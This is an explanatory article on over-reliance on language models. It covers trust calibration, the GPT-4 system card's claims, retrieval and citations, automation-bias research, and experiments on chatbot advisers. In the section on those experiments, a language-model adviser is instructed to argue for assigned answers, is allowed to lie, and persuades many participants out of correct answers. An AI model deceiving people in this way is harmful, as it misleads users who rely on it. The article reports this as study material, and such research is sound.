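# Familiarity, retrieval and over-reliance on language models

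## What over-reliance is and how familiarity came into it

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, after training on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known product built on one. People ask these products about medicine, law, homework and computer code. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read just as smoothly.

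Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct output. Researchers who studied automation in aviation and elsewhere had already encountered over-reliance and called it automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information".

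Familiarity matters here because people go back to the same product again and again, often for unrelated things. Somebody who has put a thousand questions to ChatGPT may have learned where its answers go wrong. She may also have stopped checking them. (Checking, or verification, means comparing an output with something other than the model that produced it.)

### Counting over-reliance

Trust is a user's belief or feeling that a system will give good answers. Researchers usually measure it by asking users for a rating. Reliance is whether the user acts on the output, for example by submitting the answer or running the code. People often rely more on systems they trust, but not always. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone can distrust a system and still have to use it. Ibrahim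 and colleagues add that people also rely on systems for practical reasons, such as saving time or reducing their workload. Calibration is how closely a user's estimate of the system's accuracy matches its actual accuracy.

To see how the counting works, suppose Ana and Ben ask a model the same ten questions, and it gets seven right and three wrong.

| Question | Model's answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
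| 1 | right | accepts | accepts |
| 2 | right | accepts | rejects |
| 3 | wrong | rejects | accepts |
| 4 | right | accepts | accepts |
| 5 | right | accepts | accepts |
| 6 | wrong | accepts | accepts |
| 7 | right | accepts | rejects |
| 8 | right | accepts | accepts |
| 9 | wrong | rejects | accepts |
| 10 | right | accepts | accepts |

Only the three wrong answers can count towards over-reliance. Ana accepted one of them, so her rate is 1 in 3, while Ben accepted all three. Under-reliance is measured on the seven right answers. Ana rejected none of them and Ben rejected two. If both afterwards rate their trust in the model at 6 out of 7 and guess that it was right eight times in ten, they will have the same trust rating, the same calibration (each guess is off by one question) and the same acceptance rate (each accepted eight answers). These measures don't distinguish Ben, who accepted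 every wrong answer, from Ana, who accepted one.

Real participants' behaviour also differs from their ratings. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot adviser that was wrong four times in a row. Participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them on the next question.

The rate of over-reliance also depends on the denominator. Ben accepted all three wrong answers, but these were only three of the ten answers overall. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures "overreliance risk" out of all answers. It multiplies how often a model gives wrong answers in confident language by how often people rely on confident language. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. These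 figures are predictions from two separately measured rates, not counts of accepted errors. In the invented example, the model is wrong 30% of the time, so the risk is 0.3 × 1 = 30% for Ben and 0.3 × 1/3 = 10% for Ana. The formula is useful because it shows two ways to reduce the risk. Engineers can lower the first rate by making the model more accurate, and users can lower the second by checking its answers.

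A stricter count also considers what the user thought before seeing the model's answer. Suppose Ben wrote down his own answer to each question first. On questions 3 and 6 he had already picked the same wrong answer as the model, and on question 9 he had the right one and gave it up. Raees and Papangelis describe a "traditional" count, which treats all three cases as over-reliance, and an "appropriateness" count, which includes only question 9 because the model's advice led him to give up a correct answer. About ten of their 22 experiments used the traditional count and about ten the appropriateness count; the remaining two used a scheme with a separate label for every combination. Two research teams could therefore report over-reliance rates that differ by a factor of three for the same behavior.

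Scoring people by outcomes can penalize sensible decisions. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review by Microsoft researchers, use an example from the computer scientists Fok and Weld. A person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. She is unsure, so she takes the AI's answer, which happens to be a rare wrong one. Judged by outcome, she over-relied, even though her strategy was sensible. Passi and colleagues think that grading the strategy may suit language models better, partly because most studies assume an output is either wholly right or wholly wrong, while a model's answer can be right in some sentences and wrong in others.

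This objection is a strong one for regular users. Someone who has stopped checking a tool that is almost never wrong on her kind of question may have made a good decision, and a count of accepted errors alone won't show that. But she needs to know how accurate the tool is on those questions, which is again a matter of calibration, and she can't know this if she has merely stopped checking.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which people substitute the model for their own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone who has a model draft all his letters but reads every draft closely isn't over-relying on it, though he may lose some of his ability to write them himself.

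### Three kinds of familiarity

"Familiarity" has several meanings in this literature, and they predict different things. Subject familiarity is knowledge of the topic a question is about. A pharmacist asked whether two drugs are safe together may already know the answer, even if she has never used a chatbot. System familiarity is experience using a particular model or product. A student who has used ChatGPT every day for two years has it, though he may know no pharmacology. AI literacy, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, is knowledge of how such models work and fail. A computer scientist can have it from reading a good deal about them, even if she rarely uses one.

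The pharmacist can catch a wrong answer just by reading it, but the student can't. His two years help only if he got what researchers call feedback, meaning that he found out which of the earlier answers were wrong. The computer scientist knows that models make things up, so she has a reason to check the answer, but she doesn't learn from this what the drugs do.

Researchers often mix up these kinds of familiarity. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 experiments by who took part, with "Domain/AI Users" in one category and novices in another, so the pharmacist and the computer scientist would have been grouped together. Only two experiments were in the first category, and the other twenty were with novices. Passi and colleagues name "user expertise" as a factor in over-reliance and explain it by the knowledge needed to check outputs, which is mostly familiarity with the subject. Ibrahim and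 colleagues use "user experience" to mean how much people use chatbots. Jones and colleagues kept the kinds apart by varying the adviser's track record and asking participants about their expertise in physics, logic and probability in a separate survey.

Outside the laboratory, people who have one kind of familiarity tend to have the others too. A software developer who uses a coding assistant probably knows the subject, the product and something about how models fail. If a study finds only that experienced users accept fewer errors, any of the three could explain the result.

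### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, an account of the model's risks included in the technical report (OpenAI, 2023), has two passages relevant to familiarity.

A passage in section 2.2 is about hallucinations, which are content that a model makes up and presents as fact. OpenAI wrote that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users build trust when the model gives them true information in areas where they have "some familiarity". Familiarity here means knowledge of the subject. For example, an accountant might ask GPT-4 about tax rules, see that the answers are good, and then ask it about her mother's heart medicine. She trusts the model because she could check its tax answers, but she doesn't know enough about cardiology to notice an error. She needs to have used the model a few times to build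 that trust, but the argument doesn't depend on long use itself making people careless.

It does require the model to be good at tax, since otherwise the accountant would notice its mistakes and trust it less. It also requires her trust to carry over from tax to medicine, when she could just as well conclude only that the model is good at tax. OpenAI offered no test of either condition.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had already suggested a version of this idea. It says that a model with correct output 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one with correct output 50% of the time, because people would come to rely heavily on the better model. Out of 100 answers, the worse model gives 50 wrong ones and the better model gives one. If users accept just 2% of the worse model's errors, they accept one error per hundred answers, as many as they would if they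 believed everything the better model said. So it is hard for the better model to mislead people more often per question. The argument works only if people ask the better model far more questions, or use it where mistakes do much more harm. That may well happen, but it is a claim about what people use a model for, and measuring how closely they read its answers would not confirm or refute it.

The other passage, section 2.13, is about over-reliance. OpenAI says there that over-reliance occurs when users "excessively trust and depend on the model". This definition is looser than the behavioural one because it does not distinguish between trust, reliance and dependence. The section predicts that as users grow more comfortable with the system, dependency may keep them from learning new skills or make them lose old ones. It also predicts that users will become less likely to challenge or verify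 responses as mistakes become harder to spot and general trust grows, and that over time they might pay less attention to the model's refusals and to hedging such as "I'm not sure, but". These are claims about familiarity with the system, unlike the claim about trust in section 2.2.

The evidence behind these claims is thin. The prediction about verifying has a single citation, a literature review by Passi and Vorvoreanu from June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Passi and colleagues later described that earlier work as dealing with traditional AI, such as decision-support and recommender systems. On hedging, OpenAI mentioned "early studies" suggesting that a cautious tone may itself foster over-reliance, as users come to trust the caution, but it gave no sample size, design or results. In the same section, OpenAI listed hedging among its existing remedies for over-reliance, so it was relying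 on a measure that it suspected of making the problem worse. In a later experiment that Passi and colleagues summarise, however, first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance, though they did not eliminate it. That result doesn't refute OpenAI's worry about what happens over months of use.

By contrast, OpenAI did measure the model's accuracy. On its internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding additions to a text it was told to stick to. So OpenAI had measured the model's errors in the multiplication above, but it was guessing about the users.

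### Retrieval, sources and the plugins announcement

A model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval adds a step before the answer: software fetches documents or web pages that seem relevant to the question and puts their text into the model's input, next to the question. One way to find the relevant text is an ordinary search engine. Another is to turn every passage in a collection into a list of numbers, called an embedding, do the same with the question, and favour the passages whose numbers line up best with the question's. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, give the rule as

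p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query)),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The higher the sum, the likelier the software is to pick the passage. Grounding means basing the answer on such retrieved text, or on the result from a tool, instead of on training alone. A tool is any outside program the model can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a booking service. A source, or citation, is a document or link that the product shows with the answer as its support.

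In 2023, OpenAI called the tools that ChatGPT could use "plugins". It announced them on 23 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). Firms including the travel company Expedia and the shopping service Instacart built the first ones, and OpenAI ran a web browser and a tool that executes Python code. It also published the code for a retrieval plugin that searches a person's or company's own files, notes and emails. The browser plugin displayed the websites it had visited and cited its sources in the answer. OpenAI has since deprecated plugins.

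*ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's post about the launch, refers back to the system card. OpenAI wrote that models with access to outside data can support their responses with references, which let users double-check the output, "potentially mitigating" the risks of over-reliance. The cautious wording is justified because users may not follow the links, and OpenAI gave no figures on how many do.

The company's own researchers had noticed this problem fifteen months earlier. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted what it found. Nakano and colleagues reported that it made false statements less often than plain GPT-3, but that its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations, and that this could lead to over-reliance. They also noted that users could easily follow up the sources and judge for themselves. The plugins post cites WebGPT as an inspiration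 and repeats the point about checking sources, but leaves out the warning about over-reliance.

The card and the post leave three questions that need evidence: whether using a model makes people check it less, whether grounding removes the errors, and whether the sources beside a grounded answer help people catch the mistakes that remain. Even if grounding removes many errors, people could accept as many wrong answers as before if the sources make them less likely to notice mistakes. Suppose a search tool cuts the errors of Ana's model from 30% of answers to 15%, but the links lead her to accept two-thirds of the wrong answers instead of one-third. She would still accept a wrong answer 10% of the time.

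## Theories of how experience changes trust and checking

Long before ChatGPT, psychologists and engineers studied whether pilots, ships' crews and industrial plant operators check a machine less the longer they use it. They concluded that people learn how good a machine is by watching it work, but also tend to stop watching a machine that works well.

Theory can identify conditions under which experience would make users more or less careful, but it can't establish how many users of language models meet those conditions. Failures were also easier to spot in the older experiments than in a chat with a language model. An operator who looks at the right gauge can usually see that an automatic pump has failed, whereas a wrong sentence looks much like a right one.

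### How trust follows performance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, brought this research together. They begin with industrial examples of over-reliance and under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See trace both failures partly to trust that doesn't match what the machine can do.

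A person's trust in a system can be about right overall but wrong for particular functions or at particular times. Lee and See therefore describe two kinds of specificity. Functional specificity is the degree to which people trust each function of a system separately. The accountant who trusts a model on heart medicine because it did well on tax has low functional specificity. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust keeps up with changes in the system's abilities.

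Trust can rest on a system's record, on an understanding of how it works, or on what its designers built it to do. A new user has no record to go on, so she may start from the product's stated purpose or from what her friends say about it. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in another review called *Trust in automation*, use the term learned trust for the trust that results once experience adds a record. They reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers, dated January 2002 to June 2013, and distinguished learned trust from two other layers, dispositional trust, which is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and situational trust, which depends on circumstances such as workload and self-confidence.

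Only learned trust comes from familiarity with the system, but all three kinds of trust can affect what a regular user does. People who are disposed to trust AI may use it more in the first place, so a comparison of heavy and light users could find a difference that use didn't cause. A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make people careless, either. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though they say this needs more research.

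Learned trust changes quickly at first. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, who studied automated driving, describe early trust as vague and unstable, and say that it settles as the user gets to know the system. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe the change in trust after a fault. The simplest equation of this kind is

dT/dt = (P − T) / τ,

where T is trust, P is the performance that the user perceives, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast trust adjusts. If perceived performance drops, trust falls fastest right away and then more slowly, covering about 63% of the gap after a time τ. The time-series equation that researchers fitted to operators' behaviour accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in their patterns of reliance. So trust does follow performance, with a delay.

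Trust depends on P because it can respond only to the performance that the user perceives. Lee and See point out that people may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust keeps growing even if faults occasionally occur. Small initial differences in trust can also grow. If one operator trusts a controller slightly more than her colleague does, she may switch it on, see it work and trust it more. Her colleague, who keeps to manual control, learns little about the controller and so has no reason to change his mind.

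### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is a decline in how well people monitor automation. Researchers used to treat it separately from automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by the kind of mistake the machine makes. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a drug has given incorrect advice. If it gives the right dose but leaves out a dangerous interaction, the advice is missing, and the user will notice only if she was checking for interactions herself.

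Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and proposed a single model of both, in which attention is central. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

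Lee and See's review describes some of the experiments behind this view. People became worse at detecting failures in a highly reliable system when they had other tasks besides monitoring it, but detected almost all of them when monitoring was their only task. Researchers found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, which addressed possible objections that the participants were inexperienced or the failures unrealistically frequent.

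The pilots knew a great deal about flying, so their complacency is a serious problem for the idea that experience alone protects people. The experiments show that experience failed to prevent complacency when attention was limited, but not that experience made anybody complacent. The GPT-4 system card's prediction that users check less as they grow comfortable with a model depends on this second, stronger claim.

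Complacency can also be partly reversed by having people temporarily do the automated task themselves. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants monitored an automated display of engine status while doing other tasks. One group took over the monitoring by hand for ten minutes and was substantially better afterwards at detecting failures of the automation. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces both this effect and the basic decline in monitoring in a computer simulation built from simple connected units. The simulation makes it plausible that monitoring can decline without a deliberate decision to stop, though a model that fits known results may not be the right explanation of them.

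### How one missed error can end checking

People can also stop checking because they have drawn a sensible conclusion from incomplete evidence, which has little to do with attention. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Clara starts using a model with no idea how accurate it is. She treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians write as a Beta(1,1) belief. After she has counted r right answers and w wrong ones, her estimate of the model's accuracy is

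(r + 1) / (r + w + 2).

She gets 20 answers, 18 right and 2 wrong. She counts an answer as right unless she notices an error, and she doesn't always notice. Checking an answer takes her 1 minute, while accepting a wrong one loses her 10 minutes. If she thinks the chance of an error is p, she expects to lose 10p minutes by not checking, so checking is worth the time when p is above 10%.

| Errors Clara notices | Estimated accuracy | Estimated error rate | Expected loss if she doesn't check | Does checking pay? |
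|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19/22 = 86% | 14% | 1.4 minutes | yes |
| 1 | 20/22 = 91% | 9% | 0.9 minutes | no |
| 0 | 21/22 = 95% | 5% | 0.5 minutes | no |

If she notices both errors, she keeps checking. If she misses just one, she stops.

So far, Clara may not have been wrong to stop checking. The model got 2 of 20 answers wrong, and if its long-run error rate is also 10%, she will lose as much time on average by checking every answer as by checking none. But once she has stopped, she finds out about an error only if it causes a problem that she can see and trace back to the model. She counts every other error as a right answer. If the error rate on next month's questions is 20%, she will lose an average of 2 minutes per question to errors, when checking would have taken 1, while her estimate of the model's accuracy keeps rising.

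Bad luck early on can have the same effect even if checking catches every error. Suppose Clara checks every answer until her estimated error rate drops below 10%, and then checks none. If she finds no errors, her estimate after nine answers is 1/11, or 9%, so she stops checking. A model that is wrong 20% of the time will get its first nine answers right with probability 0.8⁹, so about 13% of users who follow Clara's rule would stop checking after nine questions, although checking this model is worth the time.

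The illustration assumes that a check always takes a minute, that every accepted error does equal harm, and that the model's error rate is the same on every question until Clara's questions change. It also assumes that Clara doesn't allow for errors she has missed. If she knew that she notices only about half of them, she would take one noticed error as a sign that there had been two, and she would keep checking.

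Clara also considers only the current question, although checking an answer can also help her judge later ones. Lee and See mention "exploratory behavior", in which operators knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. Clara could do something similar by checking one answer in ten at random. This would take an average of 0.1 minutes per question, and with an error rate of 20% she would find an error about once every 50 questions. A user who can stop checking entirely is much more exposed than one who keeps making a few spot checks.

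Real trust needn't follow this formula, but it shares some of its features. A first right answer raises Clara's estimate from 50% to 67%. After 20 answers that all seemed right, another right answer raises it by only 0.2 percentage points, which resembles the settling that Kraus and colleagues describe. An error at that point would lower it by about 4 points. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants did 40 memory trials, giving their own answer before getting a recommendation from an automated aid. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

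This could mean that people give failures extra weight, or that they expected the aid to be right, in which case a failure should change their minds more, as it does in Clara's case. Either way, it helps calibration only where users find out about the failures.

### From familiar questions to unfamiliar ones

So far Clara has kept one count for all topics. Now suppose she is an accountant, her 20 questions were about tax, and all the answers were right. Then she asks about heart medicine, which she knows nothing about. If the tax answers count fully as evidence about medicine, her estimated error rate is 1/22, or about 5%, and she doesn't check. If they count for nothing, her estimate is back at 50% and she checks.

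Neither extreme seems reasonable. A model that does well on tax is probably better at medicine than one that gets everything wrong, but it could still be a poor guide to drugs. Suppose each tax answer counts as a fraction k of a medical answer as evidence. After twenty right answers on tax, Clara estimates the model's error rate in medicine as 1/(2 + 20k). Checking stops being worthwhile when k is above 0.4. At k = 0.25, she estimates a 14% chance of error and checks the answer, and at k = 0.5 she estimates 8% and doesn't. Her decision therefore depends on k, which she has probably never thought about and can't learn from medical answers whose errors she can't see.

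For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people who have seen what a model gets right or wrong judge where else it will succeed. The examples covered 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large collections of test questions for language models. Language-processing software could predict people's judgements, so they weren't random. The researchers then tested whether models did well where people expected them to. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to use them for.

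An invented case shows how that can happen. A weak model gets 60% of Clara's tax questions right and would get 50% of her medical questions right. She sees how bad it is at tax, so she never asks it about medicine. A stronger model gets 98% right on tax and 80% on medicine. Impressed by its tax answers, she asks it 50 medical questions and gets 10 wrong answers. She ends up with more wrong medical answers from the stronger model, even though it is better at both subjects.

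Vafa and colleagues show that a model's successes can lead people to use it in the wrong places, which fills part of a gap in the older argument that a more accurate model may be more hazardous. Their result covers where people choose to use a model, but not whether they check its answers or whether months of use would improve their generalisations.

Lee and See report evidence that people can keep their trust in one system separate from their trust in another. In simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller didn't reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This is probably harder with a language model, because the operators could see that the controllers were separate devices, whereas ChatGPT answers questions about tax and medicine in the same window and in much the same tone.

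Subject familiarity also affects how people respond to the errors they notice. In a study of a car navigation aid, which Lee and See also summarise, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. Lee and See attribute the difference to self-confidence, since drivers in the familiar city could find their own way. By the same reasoning, Clara might abandon a model over a bad answer about tax but keep using it for medicine after a similar mistake, because she doesn't know enough medicine to manage without it.

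### When experience makes users better at checking

Clara's example makes experience look less useful than it often is. If errors are frequent and visible and follow a pattern, regular use should teach people a lot about when to check.

Frequent errors make a lucky start unlikely. If a model is wrong 30% of the time, only about 4% of users would find that its first nine answers were all right. A user will also count visible errors even if she never checks on purpose. For example, a programmer who runs a model's code will see many of its mistakes when the program crashes. And if the errors follow a pattern, a user can learn which answers to check, which is more useful than knowing the average error rate.

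Suppose a fifth of a user's questions involve long arithmetic, and the model gets half of those wrong and everything else right, so its overall error rate is 10%. If, as in Clara's case, each check takes one minute and each accepted error loses ten, checking all of 100 answers would take 100 minutes, and checking none would lose 100 minutes to the ten errors. A user who has learned this pattern checks only the 20 arithmetic answers. She catches every error in 20 minutes, a fifth of the time a careful newcomer would spend checking all 100 answers.

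The automation research supports this account. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced operators' trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error, according to Lee and See. When a machine kept failing in the same way, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. People also relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. In a study of a partly reliable aid for predicting aircraft paths, knowing that the aid was imperfect helped pilots divide their attention between its predictions and the raw data.

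These findings are consistent with the experiments on complacency, because an operator who has learned how a machine fails can still miss a failure while attending to three other things. But they mean that a drop in checking isn't by itself a sign of over-reliance, since the user in the arithmetic example has good reasons for checking much less than a newcomer.

Some uses of language models meet the three conditions better than others. A programmer gets an error message within seconds when the model's code fails to run, but a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may never learn that the answer was wrong. Two people could therefore use the same product for the same number of hours and differ greatly in how well they can judge it. As models improve, they make fewer errors, so users get fewer chances per hour to learn from one.

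### What happens when the model changes

A pattern a user has learned in a model's behavior is useful only while it holds. When a company replaces the model behind a product, old errors may disappear and new ones may appear, and the user's experience is with a model she no longer uses.

Suppose an update makes the model in the arithmetic example perfect at arithmetic, but it now gets 4 of the other 80 answers wrong. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. The user still spends 20 minutes checking the 20 arithmetic answers, where she finds no errors, and she loses another 40 minutes by accepting the 4 new errors. She loses 60 minutes in total, up from 20 before the update, even though the model has improved. If she had checked nothing, she would have lost 40 minutes, so a newcomer without her checking habits could do better than she does.

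She may take a long time to discover the change. If she also checks one in ten of her other answers, she makes 8 of these checks per hundred questions. One in 20 of those answers is wrong, so she will need about 250 questions, on average, to find the first new error. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks temporal specificity. Telling her only that the new model is more accurate wouldn't help her much, because she needs to know where the errors now occur.

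The older research gives some reason to expect trust to adjust slowly. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as having inertia, and report that trust is more resilient when a system starts out reliable and gets worse than when it starts out unreliable and gets better. A user whose model declines after a good first year may therefore keep trusting it for too long. They also report that low initial reliability led to lower trust and reliance even after the system improved, so somebody who gave up on a chatbot after a few bad answers in 2023 may still be avoiding it although its successors are much better.

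These studies varied the reliability of machines other than language models, so it is an inference that the same thing happens when a company updates a language model. Language model users may have an advantage, because they can test a model without relying on it by asking questions they already know the answers to. An operator running a pump by hand usually can't see how the automatic controller would have performed.

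### Telling a sensible reduction from complacency

A user who accepts a wrong answer without checking may have misjudged how often the model is wrong and acted sensibly on that belief, as Clara does after missing an error. Or she may have judged the error rate well enough to know that checking is worthwhile, but not checked because she was busy or out of the habit. Only the second case is complacency in the sense of a failure to monitor. She may also have done nothing wrong, if the model makes so few mistakes that checking isn't worth her time.

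Lee and See raise this last point against the complacency experiments. They cite the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, who argues that operators who miss a failure may be following a "eutactic" pattern of monitoring, which balances the time and attention that looking takes against the probability of a fault. On this view, a missed failure can't prove complacency. A researcher would have to work out how often the operators should have looked and show that they looked less often.

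The effect of having several tasks is ambiguous for the same reason. Complacent people would check less when other work competes for their attention, but so would people who sensibly weigh the benefit of checking against the time it takes from that work. The improvement after ten minutes of manual control fits complacency better. Doing a job by hand doesn't obviously teach people how often the automation fails, so renewed attention explains the result more easily than a new estimate of the failure rate.

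Other predictions are easier to tell apart.

| What changes | If she has reduced checking sensibly | If she has become complacent |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake would now do far more harm | She starts checking again | She goes on accepting answers |
| She learns that the model is wrong more often than she thought | She checks more if the new rate makes it worthwhile | She changes little, or soon slips back |
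| A researcher asks her to estimate the error rate | Her estimate is low enough to justify what she does | Her estimate may be high enough that she ought to be checking |

The potential harm makes an especially good test because the difference can be so large. Suppose a wrong answer about heart medicine would be as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. Spending 1 minute on checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.1%. Even if Clara missed both errors in her first 20 answers and fully applied that experience to medicine, she would still put the chance of an error at about 5% and expect to lose 45 minutes by not checking. If she still accepts the answer without checking, missed errors and overgeneralisation can't explain why.

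The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If Clara stopped checking because she had missed an error, showing her which answers were wrong should make her start again, provided that checking is worthwhile. Experiments can test this by giving participants such feedback. If the problem is attention, telling her the error rate may do little, and practice may not help much either, as Parasuraman and Manzey found. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to record how often the model was wrong, how often the user thought it was wrong, how serious the consequences of a mistake were for her, and whether she checked.

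## Experiments that follow reliance over repeated use

In an experiment, researchers can decide how often an adviser is right and whether its users find out. If they randomly assign people to versions of the adviser, a clear difference in reliance comes from the version and not from the kind of person who would choose it. But most of these experiments last only a single session.

### Five questions with a chatbot adviser

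Jones and colleagues, whose chatbot kept persuading people after four wrong answers, ran four experiments of this kind. Each participant first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two options and saying how confident they were. The questions were tricky. For example, participants had to work out when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day had half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

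Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for the right answer half the time. As feedback, some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to the adviser's answer.

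| Experiment | Participants who talked to a model | Feedback | Switched after four right answers | Switched after two right, two wrong | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students, GPT-4.5 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students, GPT-4.5 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students, GPT-4.5 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students, GPT-4.5 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
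| 4 | 140 US adults, GPT-5 | yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the participant had been unsure about the fifth question, so many people might have switched anyway. The researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence, which gives zero for someone who is certain and one half for someone with no idea. In Experiment 1 this averaged 40%, so the 61% switching rate with the unhelpful adviser was still above chance. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

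The researchers had run those two experiments at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed. Experiment 3 removed this problem by assigning feedback at random. It also made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded 67% of participants and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser was slightly more persuasive than the helpful one, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

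In Experiment 3, another 217 students got a one-line hint with the supposed answer instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had been right four times, compared with 6% for a source that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People learned from the hints' track record much as they did from a conversational adviser's, so rapport doesn't seem necessary for this kind of learning. Conversation was still more persuasive overall (42% against 17%).

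Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone got feedback. Four right answers helped the model a lot, as the table shows, but hardly helped the humans, who persuaded 51% of people after four right answers and 45% after two. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often couldn't explain even a correct answer well, so they may have got less credit for being right.

### Why participants needed to see the answers

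Participants failed to learn without feedback partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Each participant had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two wrongly, and had been very confident about all four.

| Participant's first answer | Helpful adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right (2 questions) | agrees | disagrees |
| Confident and wrong (2 questions) | disagrees | agrees |

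Either way, the adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed with her twice on questions she felt sure about. Without the correct answers, she could tell which adviser she had only from the quality of the arguments. Jones and colleagues balanced the questions because earlier research on human advisers had found that people use agreement to judge who is reliable.

The balance helps control the experiment, but ordinary users often have better clues about whether an answer is right. When an accountant feels sure about a tax question, she is right far more than half the time, so an adviser that keeps contradicting her is probably wrong. The result therefore applies best to people who can't judge the answers themselves. It doesn't show that users who know the subject well would learn nothing without outside feedback.

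Participants noticed some of the false arguments. During the first four questions of the conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right, and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted the unhelpful adviser were no more sceptical of it on the fifth question. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants in Experiment 2 rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one, 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but followed both equally. So a user can notice a model's mistakes and still rely on it just as much.

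Earlier experiments with human advisers had found that people could learn, without feedback, which advisers were reliable. In one that Jones and colleagues describe, advisers estimated the dates of historical events. Anyone with a rough idea of the period can tell that an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is unreliable. A choice between two plausible options reveals less about an adviser's reliability, and a language model can make an odd answer sound plausible.

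### A good record makes the next error more persuasive

People relied more on the adviser with the better record (67% against 21%), but both advisers were wrong on the last question of Experiment 3. Two-thirds of the people who had seen the helpful adviser get four questions right gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, which is over-reliance even by the stricter measure.

Feedback, which showed people the earlier answers, reduced this kind of over-reliance on the unhelpful adviser but increased it on the helpful one. The unhelpful adviser's final error was accepted by 48% of people without feedback and 21% with it. For the helpful adviser, the figures were 38% without feedback and 67% with it. Averaged over the two advisers, people accepted the final error about equally often with feedback (44%) and without it (43%).

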